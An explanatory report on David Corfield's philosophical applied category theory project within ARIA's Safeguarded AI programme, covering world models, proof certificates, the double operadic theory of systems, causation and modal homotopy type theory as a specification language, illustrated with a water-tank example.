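# David Corfield's philosophical applied category theory and the Safeguarded AI programme

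## Who is David Corfield, and what did ARIA fund him to do?

Philosophical Applied Category Theory is a research project by the British philosopher of mathematics David Corfield. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that seeks mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of complex systems, from software to electricity grids. Corfield works in the programme's theory strand (TA1.1) alongside mathematicians and computer scientists. He uses the name PhACT for the exchange he wants between their field and philosophy.

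Category theory is the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. If an arrow f runs from A to B and an arrow g runs from B to C, they compose into a single arrow g∘f from A to C. The grouping of compositions makes no difference, so (h∘g)∘f = h∘(g∘f), and every object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. The objects can be sets and the arrows functions, or the objects can be quantities and the arrows processes that link them. For example, an arrow from rainfall to river level and another from river level to flood damage compose into an arrow from rainfall to flood damage. In the slides for *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, a talk he gave in Prague in February 2026, Corfield dates the theory's use in mathematics from the 1940s, in logic from the 1960s, in computer science from the 1970s and in physics from the 1980s. Applied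 category theory, which applies it to epidemiology, databases, robotics and many other fields, dates from the 2010s.

### Career

Corfield studied mathematics at Cambridge, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and mathematics at King's College London. Donald Gillies supervised his thesis, *Research Programmes, Logic, and Analogy* (1996). The University of Kent's staff page *Dr David Corfield* lists earlier posts at Leeds, Cambridge, Oxford and the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, where he wrote on machine learning. He joined Kent in 2007, became senior lecturer in philosophy in 2010, co-directed the Centre for Reasoning and left in July 2024. His books are *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics* (2003); *Why Do People Get Ill?* (2007), written with Darian Leader, on psychosomatic medicine; and *Modal Homotopy Type Theory* (2020), which proposes a new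 logic for philosophy.

Corfield has been interested in category theory for more than thirty years. In 2006 he founded a blog, The n-Category Café, with the mathematical physicists John Baez and Urs Schreiber, to discuss what the subject means for mathematics, physics and philosophy. Few philosophers followed him into the subject. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Category Theory*, Corfield (2023) wrote that Kent was offering humanities staff incentives to leave, and that the brighter future he foresaw "may come too late for me". In the same post he wondered whether successes in applied category theory would finally prove "unignorable".

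ARIA lists Corfield as an independent researcher. In September 2026 he moved to Prague on a Donatio Universitatis Carolinæ Chair, a grant that gives him two years at Charles University's Faculty of Mathematics and Physics. The university's *Pozvánka na přednášku „Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory“* (2026) had announced this in February.

### Early doubts about category theory and AI

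When someone asked Corfield whether category theory might help with machine learning, he replied that he saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough and suggested only a few places to look (Corfield 2007, *Category Theory in Machine Learning*).

Probability seemed to him among the most promising. A construction called a monad turns a space X into the space P(X) of probability distributions over X. Applying it twice gives P(P(X)), the distributions over distributions that Bayesian statisticians use when they are unsure of the odds. The monad also includes a map from P(P(X)) to P(X), which averages the possible distributions into one. For example, if half the coins in a bag land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, a coin drawn at random lands heads 50% of the time.

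Corfield was more speculative about kernels, the functions many learning systems then used to measure how similar two examples are. Two images of a handwritten 3 that differ in one pixel count as close, but they count as far apart if one is shifted two pixels to the right, even though it is still a 3. He wondered whether category theory could build such invariances into the kernel, and noted that Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio thought kernels were the wrong tool and advocated deep neural networks instead. He concluded that there were "no sure fire bets", and doubted that the subject was as far along as the use of categories in mathematical physics had been in 1993.

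By June 2024 Corfield sounded quite different. In his slides for *Philosophy and Innovation*, Corfield (2024) called category theory "well-suited to inferential and learning processes", including those that people can build up from parts or draw as diagrams. The next slides list funding of $31 million for Symbolica, an American AI company, and £59 million for Safeguarded AI. Investment is weak evidence that a method works, and Symbolica is an awkward example because, as Baez (2025) reported in *Category Theorists in AI*, its founder was never fully convinced by category theory and dismissed some of the category theorists he had hired.

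The question had also changed since 2007, when Corfield was asking whether categories could improve the learning algorithm. Safeguarded AI needs categories mostly to describe the world in which a trained system will act, which is much closer to what applied category theorists had been doing in the meantime.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, starts from the limits of testing. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, points out that evaluators can ask an AI model only a finite set of questions, and that finding no problems gives little confidence about the questions they did not ask. He wanted guarantees that hold across an infinite family of starting conditions, of the kind engineers aim for in nuclear power and aviation.

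Such a guarantee has several parts, which a water tank can illustrate. Suppose the tank is 100 cm deep. Each minute a controller either opens the inlet, which adds 5 cm, or keeps it shut, while users draw off an unpredictable amount of up to 3 cm.

- The **world model** is a formal description of the environment. If h is the level now, the level a minute later is h + u − d, or zero if that is negative, where the inflow u is 0 or 5 and the demand d lies anywhere between 0 and 3.
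- The **specification** is a formal statement of what must or must not happen: starting from any level up to 95 cm, the water never rises above 100 cm.
- The **proof certificate** is an argument, easy to check, that a given controller meets the specification in that world model. Let the controller open the inlet only at 90 cm or below. Then the level never passes 95 cm. From 90 cm or less, one minute adds at most 5 cm. From anywhere between 90 and 95 cm the inlet is shut, and the level cannot rise.

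Checking the certificate takes two lines of arithmetic, and the result holds for every pattern of demand for as long as the tank runs. Finding a certificate can be far harder than checking one, and the programme aims to use AI to find them.

Dalrymple insisted on a world model because safety concerns what happens in the environment. Nobody can define an overflow, for example, from the controller's inputs and outputs alone, without describing the tank. But the guarantee is only as good as the model. If the inlet valve can stick open and the model omits this, the tank can overflow even though the proof above is valid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which would be written in a language that people can read and machines can reason about. A better model of the tank would include the chance of a stuck valve, and the specification would then set an upper limit on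 the probability of an overflow.

Modelling one tank requires no new branch of mathematics, but a real water network also has pumps, software, weather and human operators, and specialists describe each of these in a different formal language. ARIA asked the TA1.1 teams for a common foundation. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, they were to define the syntax and exact meaning of languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. The intended output was a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. Dalrymple called the goal a "meta-ontology", a framework in which experts, rather than the teams, could list the kinds of thing in their own fields and join the lists together.

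According to ARIA's description, which Baez quotes, Corfield plans to overcome the limits of traditional philosophical formalisms by drawing on several disciplines through applied category theory. With the other TA1.1 teams, he will explore graded modal logic (a logic of "necessarily" and "possibly" whose operators carry a quantity, such as a degree of likelihood), type theory (a family of formal languages in which every expression has a type) and causality. From these he will "look to develop the conceptual tools" that support the wider programme. The neighbouring descriptions are more specific. Fabio Zanasi's team at University College London, for instance, undertook to provide complete sets of axioms for certain diagrams of random processes. Corfield promised no particular theorem or piece of software, so his success depends on whether the other teams find his concepts useful.

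In February 2025, the mathematician Tom Leinster asked Corfield what working for ARIA was like. Leinster was suspicious of the agency's jargon and of what he took to be its military and intelligence links. Corfield answered in the comments under Baez's post that it had largely been "great fun" to talk over ideas with so many category theorists, that he had met nothing troublesome, and that he had no reason to think the programme's very ambitious goal "less than worthy". This seems to be the closest he has come to stating a public view on AI risk or governance. Some of his colleagues have said more. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) explained why he stayed out of the programme and watched it with "profoundly mixed emotions". Matteo Capucci, who leads another TA1.1 project, replied that category theorists work too abstractly to rule out harmful uses and should encourage good ones.

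### The PhACT proposal

Before the grant, Corfield proposed the idea as a research network on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for the field. He developed it in notes on the nLab wiki, titled *PhACT, Philosophically-Applied Category Theory*. He wants the exchange to benefit both philosophers and modellers. Category theory would give philosophers a powerful formal language that captures "not just the nouns but also the verbs of any situation", because it gives processes the same standing as things. In return, philosophers would offer distinctions, refined over decades or centuries, that modellers may otherwise blur without noticing.

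Causality suited Corfield as a test case because applied category theorists and philosophers had already worked on it, largely separately. The category theorists had redrawn causal networks as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. The philosophers had developed rival theories of what a cause is. Corfield's notes list the theories below; the tank is this report's own illustration.

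| Theory | A causes B when | Why the open inlet caused the overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | events like A and events like B go together constantly | tanks with an inlet stuck open always overflow |
| Probabilistic | A makes B more likely | an open inlet raises the chance of an overflow |
| Counterfactual | without A, B would not have happened | with the inlet shut, the tank would not have overflowed |
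| Interventionist | someone could produce B by manipulating A | an engineer can make the tank overflow by opening the inlet |
| Process | a process or mechanism connects A to B | water runs through the inlet and fills the tank |
| Inferentialist | no single condition holds; causal words share a family resemblance in the inferences they allow | "the inlet flooded the tank" helps people to predict, explain and prevent floods |

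The theories agree about the inlet but disagree about other cases, and the choice between them affects the mathematics. One of Corfield's suggestions is to treat events as the objects of a category and causal relations as its arrows. Arrows that meet end to end must compose, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. On the counterfactual theory, this can fail. Suppose heavy rain falls into an open tank, the rising water trips a switch that opens a drain, and the drain prevents an overflow. The drain would have stayed shut without the rain, and if it had stayed shut during the rain, the tank would have overflowed. But the rain did not prevent an overflow, because there would have been none on a dry day. A modeller who composes the arrows therefore gets a false answer. A philosopher could help fix this, either by offering another theory of causation or by changing what the arrows mean.

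Corfield's interest in causes is related to an older dispute among philosophers over whether science is neat or messy. He told the Zulip group that he was drawn to "middle-range theory", the untidy mix of models and practices in fields such as epidemiology and ecology, and that the compositional methods of applied category theory "might provide just the right tools" for it. Baez, who was building software for epidemiologists, added that their models often have to guide a government for only a few weeks, and that epidemiologists expect to keep tinkering with them. A formalism for such work therefore has to let people replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

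Corfield copied into his notes a serious objection from the epidemiologists Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith. They argue that no topic-neutral algorithm can take over causal inference, because weighing a hypothesis against its rivals takes deep knowledge of the subject. If they are right, category theory may help people record and combine causal claims, but people will still need that knowledge to decide which claims to believe.

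### The change of plan in 2025

The programme that hired Corfield aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the consequences of what another AI agent might do and keep that agent within agreed limits. One part of the programme, the original TA2, was to train AI models for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that he had stopped selecting a TA2 team shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway.

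Nora Ammann took over as director in the spring of 2026, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, she wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for training models into the tools of TA1. The programme now aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, with cybersecurity as the first application. It is due to end in late 2027.

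The change was abrupt for the theorists. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, Baez reported that all but a few teams "have been cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted. The main project kept a software core for programming with categories, a set of example applications, and the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), a general framework for building systems from smaller parts. Baez was not a member of the programme and apologised for any errors. ARIA still marked 15 of its 22 theory projects as active in August 2026, including Corfield's, but an active project doesn't necessarily contribute to the main toolkit.

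It is hard to tell which group Corfield was in. Baez does not name him among the people building the core or writing the 300-page account of it. But in Prague, some months after the change, he was still presenting DOTS as the centre of "our approach".

His subjects remained relevant after the change. Ammann wants specifications to include claims in temporal logic, which is related to the logic of necessity and possibility. Ammann also wants them to include "counterfactual queries", such as a limit on the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. For the tank, that means comparing the chance of an overflow under the controller with the chance if nobody had touched the inlet. A modeller needs some theory of causation to work out the second number.

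## How would category theory help to guarantee what a system does?

The certificate for the water tank took two lines because there was only one tank. A city's network has many tanks, pumps and controllers, and just ten tanks with 100 possible levels each have 100^10, or 10^20, joint states. Engineers would rather prove something about each part and then combine the results. Category theory can help by giving them a precise way to state how parts join and which facts about them carry over to the whole. It cannot show that the descriptions of the parts are correct, which is its critics' main complaint.

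Corfield approaches the problem through the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), which other people built. Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers set it out, with ARIA's funding, in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025). In the slides for *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers credits Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown, Kevin Carlson and others with related work. Corfield's Prague slides, misdated 2025, introduce the theory to outsiders.

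Libkind and Myers write that people cannot agree on what a system is, "and they shouldn't have to". Instead, they ask anyone who proposes a theory of systems to answer the same questions: what counts as a system, what its interface is (the part that the outside world can interact with), how interfaces connect, and what a map from one system to another is. The answers differ for circuits, epidemics and software, but they have the same form.

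### Double categories

That form is a double category, which has two kinds of arrow, called loose and tight, and cells that relate them. In Corfield's example the objects are sets, the tight arrows are functions and the loose arrows are relations. Take a relation R between sets X and Y, a relation S between X′ and Y′, and functions f from X to X′ and g from Y to Y′. There is a cell from R to S whenever R(x, y) implies S(f(x), g(y)) for every x and y.

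For example, let R(x, y) mean that pump x feeds tank y. Let f send each pump to its district and g send each tank to its district, and let S(p, q) mean that the water company's map shows a pipe from district p to district q. The cell exists if, whenever a pump feeds a tank, the map shows a pipe from the pump's district to the tank's.

Cells also join side by side. Suppose the tanks supply houses, and a second map shows every district-to-district link from tanks to houses. If pump x feeds tank y and tank y supplies house z, the first map shows a link from x's district to y's, and the second shows a link from y's district to z's. Together they show a route from x's district to z's. The combined map doesn't need its own check, because its correctness follows from the two separate checks. DOTS applies the same kind of reasoning to machines and other systems.

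### Joining systems

In DOTS the loose direction joins systems. Corfield illustrates it with Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set of states, an update rule that determines the next state from the current state and an input, and a readout that turns each state into an output. His example has two states, 0 and 1. An input of 1 flips the state, an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, and the output is the current state. The machine therefore records whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s.

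Two of these machines can make a larger counter. The outside input i goes to the first machine, and the first machine's output goes to the second. If s1 and s2 are their states, the update rules are:

s1′ = s1 + i (mod 2)

s2′ = s2 + s1 (mod 2)

Read s1 as the ones digit of a binary number and s2 as the twos digit. Four inputs of 1 then give:

| Input | s1 | s2 | Count (2·s2 + s1) |
|---|---|---|---|
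| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Libkind and Myers, and Corfield after them, call the result a counter modulo 4. With Libkind and Myers's wiring, this is true only while every input is 1. If the count is 1 and a 0 arrives, the first machine stays at 1, but the second still receives that 1 and flips, so the count jumps to 3. To count correctly, the second machine should flip only when s1 = 1 and another 1 arrives, which makes its rule s2′ = s2 + i·s1. A plain wire cannot multiply two signals, but the general definition of an interaction in DOTS allows it. The slip is harmless in a teaching example, but it shows why the programme aims for proofs. Testing with a run of 1s would never expose the error, but an attempt to prove the claim for all inputs would fail when the input is 0.

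Other systems combine by sharing a part. A Petri net, for example, describes populations and the events that change them. In one net, an infection turns a susceptible person and an infected person into two infected people. In another, a recovery turns an infected person into a recovered one. If a modeller declares that the infected population is the same in both nets, they combine into the standard SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) model of an epidemic.

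### Maps and behaviour

The tight direction maps one system to another to study its behaviour. A map between Moore machines sends each state of one machine to a state of the other, so that running a step and then applying the map gives the same state as applying the map and then running a step.

Maps into a machine pick out things it can do. Take a clock whose states are the whole numbers and which moves from n to n + 1 at every tick. A map from the clock to the parity counter assigns one of the counter's states to each moment, following the counter's update rule. With a constant input of 1, it gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. So a run of the machine is a map from the clock to the machine. A steady state is a map from a machine with only one state. The parity counter has two steady states when the input is always 0, and none when it is always 1.

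Maps out of a system can help to show that it is safe. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that never rises as the system runs. For the tank, let V be the height of the water above 95 cm, or zero if the level is lower. The controller never lets V rise, so a tank that starts with V = 0 stays at V = 0. This is the earlier safety proof in another form. Corfield describes Lyapunov theory as mapping systems to simple stable ones, such as dy/dt = 0, where nothing changes. But an exact map to that system would give a quantity that stays constant, whereas a Lyapunov function may also fall, so the definition of a map has to allow an inequality.

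Libkind and Myers show that maps between parts combine into a map between wholes, provided they fit the wiring. For safety, engineers would like certificates to combine too. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a valve adds at most 5 cm of water a minute, assuming normal mains pressure. The tank's certificate assumes a valve of this kind. Together, the two certificates guarantee that the tank will not overflow at normal mains pressure. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It is the part of DOTS that would contribute most directly to a safety guarantee, but Libkind and Myers list it as future work, and Corfield told his Prague audience that "we look to represent" it.

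### When the parts mislead

Some facts about the parts do not combine so well. Let two graphs, G and H, share the points b1, b2 and b3:

- G has arrows a → b1 and b2 → b3.
- H has arrows b1 → b2 and b3 → z.

The joined graph has a path from a to z: a → b1 → b2 → b3 → z. Suppose an engineer summarises each graph separately by listing which exits someone can reach from each entrance. In G, someone who enters at a can leave only at b1. In H, someone who enters at b1 gets stuck at b2, and only someone who enters at b3 can reach z. Combining the lists, the engineer concludes that nobody can get from a to z. The engineer misses the path because it crosses from G into H, back into G and into H again.

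Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues use the same example with different labels in *Obstructions to Compositionality* (2023). A functor is a translation between categories that gives the same result whether things are joined before or after translating. Reachability is only a lax functor. Every path that follows from the separate lists exists in the whole, but the whole may have more. Baez and Jade Master found the same thing for Petri nets in *Open Petri Nets* (2018), where tokens can leave one net, pass through another and come back. In his Prague slides, Corfield links this laxness to emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack.

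If z is an overflow, this error is dangerous, because the engineer would certify a system that can fail. Here, adding to the lists solves the problem: if G's list also records that b2 leads to b3, and H's that b1 leads to b2, anyone can recover the path. In general the problem is harder. In a discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, Jules Hedges challenged his colleagues to find a mathematical object that measures how far a lax functor falls short. Puca and colleagues took up one of his ideas and classified the obstructions. But *Algorithmic and Extremal Obstructions Through the Language of Cohomology* (2024) concedes that detecting such failures may seem of little practical use without general methods for fixing them.

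### Philosophical questions about DOTS

Corfield's interest in DOTS is partly metaphysical. In *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories* (2025), a Zulip discussion he started, he wrote that it offers "a kind of formal metaphysics". Myers was more modest in that discussion, doubting that one of the theory's main definitions had yet "carved nature at its joints". Corfield returned to the subject in April 2026, in the slides for a talk called *Philosophical Applied Category Theory*, in which he mostly asks questions.

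**Does wiring need a direction?** The wire between the two counters has a direction, because the first machine's output becomes the second's input. The two epidemic nets share a population, so their connection has no direction. Many physical connections are like this. If a pipe joins two tanks at the bottom, the flow through it is proportional to the difference between their levels, and nothing in the equation makes either tank the input. Corfield asks what this implies about causation and time. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who in 1913 called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age", and three applied category theorists who found it useful to drop causality from their treatment of linear systems. He also notes that most philosophers keep the concept of causation, and that causal claims are common in medicine and law.

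The mathematics here is further along than the philosophy. DOTS defines both kinds of wiring exactly, and Libkind has combined them in one framework. Baez called the combination "a bit ad hoc" in the 2025 discussion, but he needs something like it. His epidemiology software lets two models share an infected population, and he also wants one model to feed an infection rate into another. Myers has a partial answer about time. In a Moore machine, time runs inside the system, as a map from a clock, and is separate from how systems are joined. The version of DOTS in the 2025 paper works best when all the parts share a clock, and Myers recommends a related structure when they don't.

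Corfield leaves open the question of causation, which matters for the counterfactual queries that Ammann wants in specifications. For example, to ask what one tank would have done if somebody had held the level in the other fixed, a modeller has to add causal information that the pipe's equation leaves out.

**How does a system represent its environment?** Corfield suggests that a system needs a model of the features of the world that matter to it. He starts from the fact that a system and its environment have dual interfaces, meaning that each one's outputs are the other's inputs. For example, a controller receives level readings from a tank and sends it valve positions. If the controller is a Moore machine, the tank can be a Mealy machine, whose output may depend on the current input as well as the state. Each state of a Mealy machine therefore fixes a response to every possible input.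 This makes the machine equivalent to a Moore machine that outputs the whole table of responses.

The equivalence lets Corfield distinguish several kinds of environment. A doorbell has one table that never changes. A shop's table changes by itself, because the same knock gets a different answer after closing time. A tank's table depends on what the controller has done so far, since every opening of the valve raises the water. These distinctions are exact, but Corfield doesn't define what would make a state of the controller represent the tank. The controller from the safety proof is a difficult case for him because it has no memory and follows a single rule. The engineer who set its threshold knew how fast the water can rise, but it isn't obvious that the controller represents this fact.

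Corfield quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that nobody could deduce an emergent property of a whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts. The path from a to z is not emergent in this sense, because anyone who has both graphs and knows how they join can find it. It went missing only because the lists left out some of the arrows. Puca and colleagues give an example closer to Broad's definition. Two entangled quantum particles can have a joint state that no pair of separate states reproduces.

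Corfield's own suggestion uses both directions of a double category. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed system with a simpler one, as the district maps do. He proposes to compare joining the parts and then coarse-graining the result with coarse-graining each part and then joining them. Suppose a pump in district A feeds one tank in district B, and a different tank in B supplies a house in district C. The joined detailed plans show that no water gets from the pump to the house, but the joined district maps show a route from A to B to C. This error is the reverse of the one in the graphs, because the simplified parts now predict too much. If the pump is contaminated, the district maps give a false alarm, which is usually better than missing a real danger.

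Corfield only sketches this comparison and points to similar work by Leo Lobski and Fabio Zanasi. He is more precise about random processes, translating "each effect has a sufficient cause" and "each cause is necessary for its effects" into standard conditions on arrows. In his working notes, *Categorical systems theory*, last revised in June 2026, he separates "firm points" from "speculation". The firm points are mostly other mathematicians' results, including a construction by Sophie Raynor that may provide rules for zooming in and out of networks.

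### When the model is wrong

Even with a perfect theory of composition, we can prove things only about models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals for guaranteed safety need models that nobody can build. Modelling the relevant biology would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Better theorem provers don't answer this objection, since they work just as well on a false model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

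Supporters of guaranteed safety concede part of the point. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Agustín Martínez Suñé, replying to a critic who thought the approach promised a failure rate of zero, pointed out that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That is a fair correction, but the calculated limit may still be far too low if, for example, the model gives a valve a one-in-a-million chance of sticking and the true figure is one in a thousand.

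A better answer is to make the model allow everything the world can do, and perhaps more. The tank model already treats demand this way, so its proof holds for any demand within the assumed range. But a model can allow too much to be useful. If the tank model allowed the inlet to add 20 cm a minute, nobody could prove that a controller which opens the inlet at 90 cm is safe.

Ammann defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and much of the discussion that followed was about whether useful models of this kind are possible. One commenter on Ammann's post called the claim "risible", while another thought the approach could still improve software security. In a third comment, someone asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. I find the sceptics persuasive about psychology but much less so about software, because the code describes most of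 what the program will do.

 

A system with a guarantee still needs monitoring, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The commenter who called the claim risible overlooked this when arguing that anyone with a real guarantee would have no need to monitor the system. The tank is safe as long as the inlet adds at most 5 cm a minute, so the engineer knows from the certificate to measure how fast the water rises. If it ever rises faster, the model is wrong and an alarm can cut off the supply. In a large network, assume-guarantee reasoning would give engineers a list of such conditions for the whole system.

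Corfield's interest in messy, provisional models suggests another use for DOTS. Epidemiologists, for example, expect to replace their models. Suppose they use the SIR net for a town with 100 susceptible people. They can prove that there will be at most 100 new infections, since nobody in the net becomes susceptible again. Then they learn that immunity wears off quickly, and switch to a net in which people who recover are immediately susceptible. The limit of 100 no longer holds, because the same person can catch the disease repeatedly.

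Libkind and Myers describe a map from the first net to the second, which merges the recovered people with the susceptible ones. It turns every course the epidemic can take in the first net into a possible course in the second. So a limit on infections that holds for every course in the second net also holds in the first, but a limit proved in the first may fail in the second. A modeller can use the map to see which guarantees still hold after a change of model and which need a new proof. Epidemiologists would still need case records to find out whether people catch the disease twice.

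## What would modal homotopy type theory add as a language for specifications?

Proving that a system is safe requires a specification of what "safe" means. One candidate language for writing it is modal homotopy type theory, which Corfield originally proposed for use in philosophy. In *Modal Homotopy Type Theory*, a book about language, metaphysics and mathematics, Corfield (2020) argued that it serves philosophers better than set theory, first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") and modal logic, which adds "necessarily" and "possibly". The theory starts with dependent types, then adds homotopy types and modal types, and the three are not equally useful for specifications.

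### Dependent types

In first-order logic, variables range over one domain. "All ravens are black" therefore means that everything in the domain, including tables and numbers, is black if it is a raven. In type theory, each variable has a type, such as Raven or Person, and a computer can reject a question like "Is this number open or shut?" A type can also depend on an element of another type. For example, Days(m) has 31 elements if m is January and 30 if m is June.

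Propositions are also types, and their elements are proofs. Corfield (2022), in *Graded modalities and dependent type theory*, gives the example of someone who had a whisky at 10am and a gin and tonic at 11am. The type "drinks you've had this morning" has two elements. The proposition "you've been drinking this morning" has only one, because either drink makes it true and it doesn't matter which. Type theorists call the step from the type of drinks to the proposition "truncation". On this approach, a specification is a type and a proof certificate is an element of it.

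Corfield's main example of what dependent types can do is a puzzle about the sentence "every farmer who owns a donkey beats it". A word-for-word translation into first-order logic gives:

∀x (Farmer(x) ∧ ∃y (Donkey(y) ∧ Owns(x, y)) → Beats(x, y))

This fails because the last y is outside the brackets that introduce the donkey, so "it" refers to nothing. Logicians usually rephrase the sentence as "all farmers beat any donkey that they own", which works but changes its structure. *Dependent types*, a draft of the book's second chapter, presents a solution that Göran Sundholm published in 1986. It uses two constructions:

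- The **dependent sum** Σ(x : A) B(x) contains every pair (a, b) in which a belongs to A and b belongs to B(a).
- The **dependent product** Π(x : A) B(x) contains every function that picks an element of B(a) for each a in A.

Let D be the type Σ(x : Farmer) Σ(y : Donkey) Owns(x, y). Each element z of D consists of a farmer f(z), a donkey d(z) and a proof that the farmer owns the donkey. The sentence becomes Π(z : D) Beats(f(z), d(z)), and "it" is translated as d(z). If Ann owns two donkeys and Bob owns none, D has two elements, and a proof of the sentence must show that Ann beats each of her donkeys.

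"If a valve sticks, an alarm reports it" has the same form, and in a network of 500 valves it matters which valve "it" refers to. But Sundholm's formula always covers *every* donkey. On this reading, "If a failed pump has a backup, the controller starts it" would require the controller to start both backups of a pump that has two. Engineers would still have to check that the formula matches what they meant.

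### Homotopy types

Two elements of a set are either the same or different. Homotopy type theory also allows types whose elements can be the same in several ways. In the draft chapter's example, the elements are finite sets, and an identity between two of them is a one-to-one matching. There are therefore six identities between two sets of three things. Under an axiom called univalence, equivalent types are identical, so any proof about one also applies to the other.

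This could help when engineers replace one description of a system with another. Suppose two sensors monitor two tanks, with limits of 100 cm on the first sensor's reading and 60 cm on the second's. There are two ways to match sensors to tanks, and the wrong one gives each tank the other's limit. In homotopy type theory, a proof that the two descriptions are equivalent includes the choice of matching.

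Engineers can record the matching in simpler systems too. Corfield (2024), in *Homotopy type theory and its modal variants*, notes that the proof assistant Lean has no higher types, because it treats any two proofs of the same identity as equal. Mathematicians are nevertheless using Lean to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The advantages Corfield claims over Lean are in geometry and in constructing new mathematical theories. Computer scientists have some interest in the homotopy part. Kristensen (2022), in *Cubical modal type theories*, combined one version of it with modal types to help verify programs that use recursion. Still, homotopy is probably the part of Corfield's logic that specifications need least.

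### Modal types

Corfield treats a necessary truth as one that stays true when circumstances vary. His first example is dogs that each have one owner. A dog is "possibly a pug" if its owner has at least one pug, and "necessarily a pug" if its owner has only pugs. The circumstances that vary here are the dogs that share an owner, whereas in the usual philosophical case they are possible worlds.

Let W be a type of worlds, and let P(w) be the type of ways in which something can hold in world w. For example, the worlds could be three kinds of weather, and P(w) the pumps that can drain a flooded tank in weather w:

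| | Rain | Frost | Storm | Dependent sum | Dependent product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pumps | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| One pump now works in frost | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |

The sum contains every pairing of a kind of weather with a pump that works in it. The product contains every plan that names a working pump for each kind of weather. At first there is no such plan, because no pump works in frost. Once one pump works in frost, there are two plans, because the operators can choose between two pumps in the rain.

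Neither the sum nor the product depends on today's weather, but people should be able to claim "possibly P" or "necessarily P" in a particular world and compare that claim with P there. Corfield therefore pulls both types back to W, which means attaching a copy of each to every world. The copies of the sum give "possibly P" (◇P), and the copies of the product give "necessarily P" (□P). A pump that works today gives an element of ◇P, and a plan for all weathers gives a pump for today. These are the familiar rules that what is actual is possible and what is necessary is actual.

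The types contain the plans themselves, while ordinary modal logic expresses only whether a plan exists. If the engineers need only that yes-or-no answer, they can truncate the types to get it.

In *Modal Types Revisited*, Corfield (2018) shared a draft of his chapter on modality, and one reader welcomed its replacement of all-embracing "possible worlds" with a local "domain of variation". This suits safety work, because a guarantee should state which conditions it covers. The things in each world can also vary. *Modal Types* (2013), an earlier discussion on Corfield's blog, distinguishes the possible players of actual teams from the possible players of possible teams. Similarly, a proof that no installed valve can leak doesn't cover a valve the company may install tomorrow.

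### Counterfactuals

In type theory, a context is a list of assumptions. Each assumption can depend on earlier ones, so a context can represent a story. Corfield's example begins with a man, a bar, the man's walking into the bar, a tune and his whistling it. To ask what would have happened if he hadn't whistled, Corfield suggests going back to a point before the whistling and continuing the story differently. He credits the idea to Aarne Ranta, who published it in 1991. One could also use this idea to measure how close two worlds are, by how much of their history they share.

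Suppose a context for the tank lists these events:

1. The water stands at 90 cm.
2. The inlet sticks open.
3. Heavy rain falls into the tank.
4. The tank overflows.

To ask whether the tank would have overflowed if the inlet had not stuck, the modeller goes back to the first line. This removes the rain as well, although the rain had nothing to do with the inlet. The rain would have stayed if the modeller had happened to list it first. Corfield mentions an alternative that would avoid this problem by following the dependencies between assumptions instead of their order. The modeller would then keep the rain and remove only the stuck inlet and the overflow. But the type theory doesn't determine whether the rain alone would fill the tank. The modeller still needs a world model for that, and for the counterfactual probabilities that Ammann wants.

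### Graded modality

Corfield's ARIA project mentions graded modal logic, in which "necessarily" comes in different strengths. In his 2022 slides, a stronger necessity covers a wider range of variation. For example, whatever is true of everyone in your country is true of everyone in your town, but not the reverse. In *Graded Modalities*, Corfield (2022) suggests judging how necessary a historical event was by how much conditions could have changed without preventing it.

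Here is a toy safety requirement in this style, which is an illustration and not Corfield's own. Let W_r contain every run of the water tank that starts at 95 cm or below and in which the inlet adds at most r cm a minute. Let □_r P mean that P holds in every run in W_r. The requirement is:

□_10 (the level never exceeds 100 cm)

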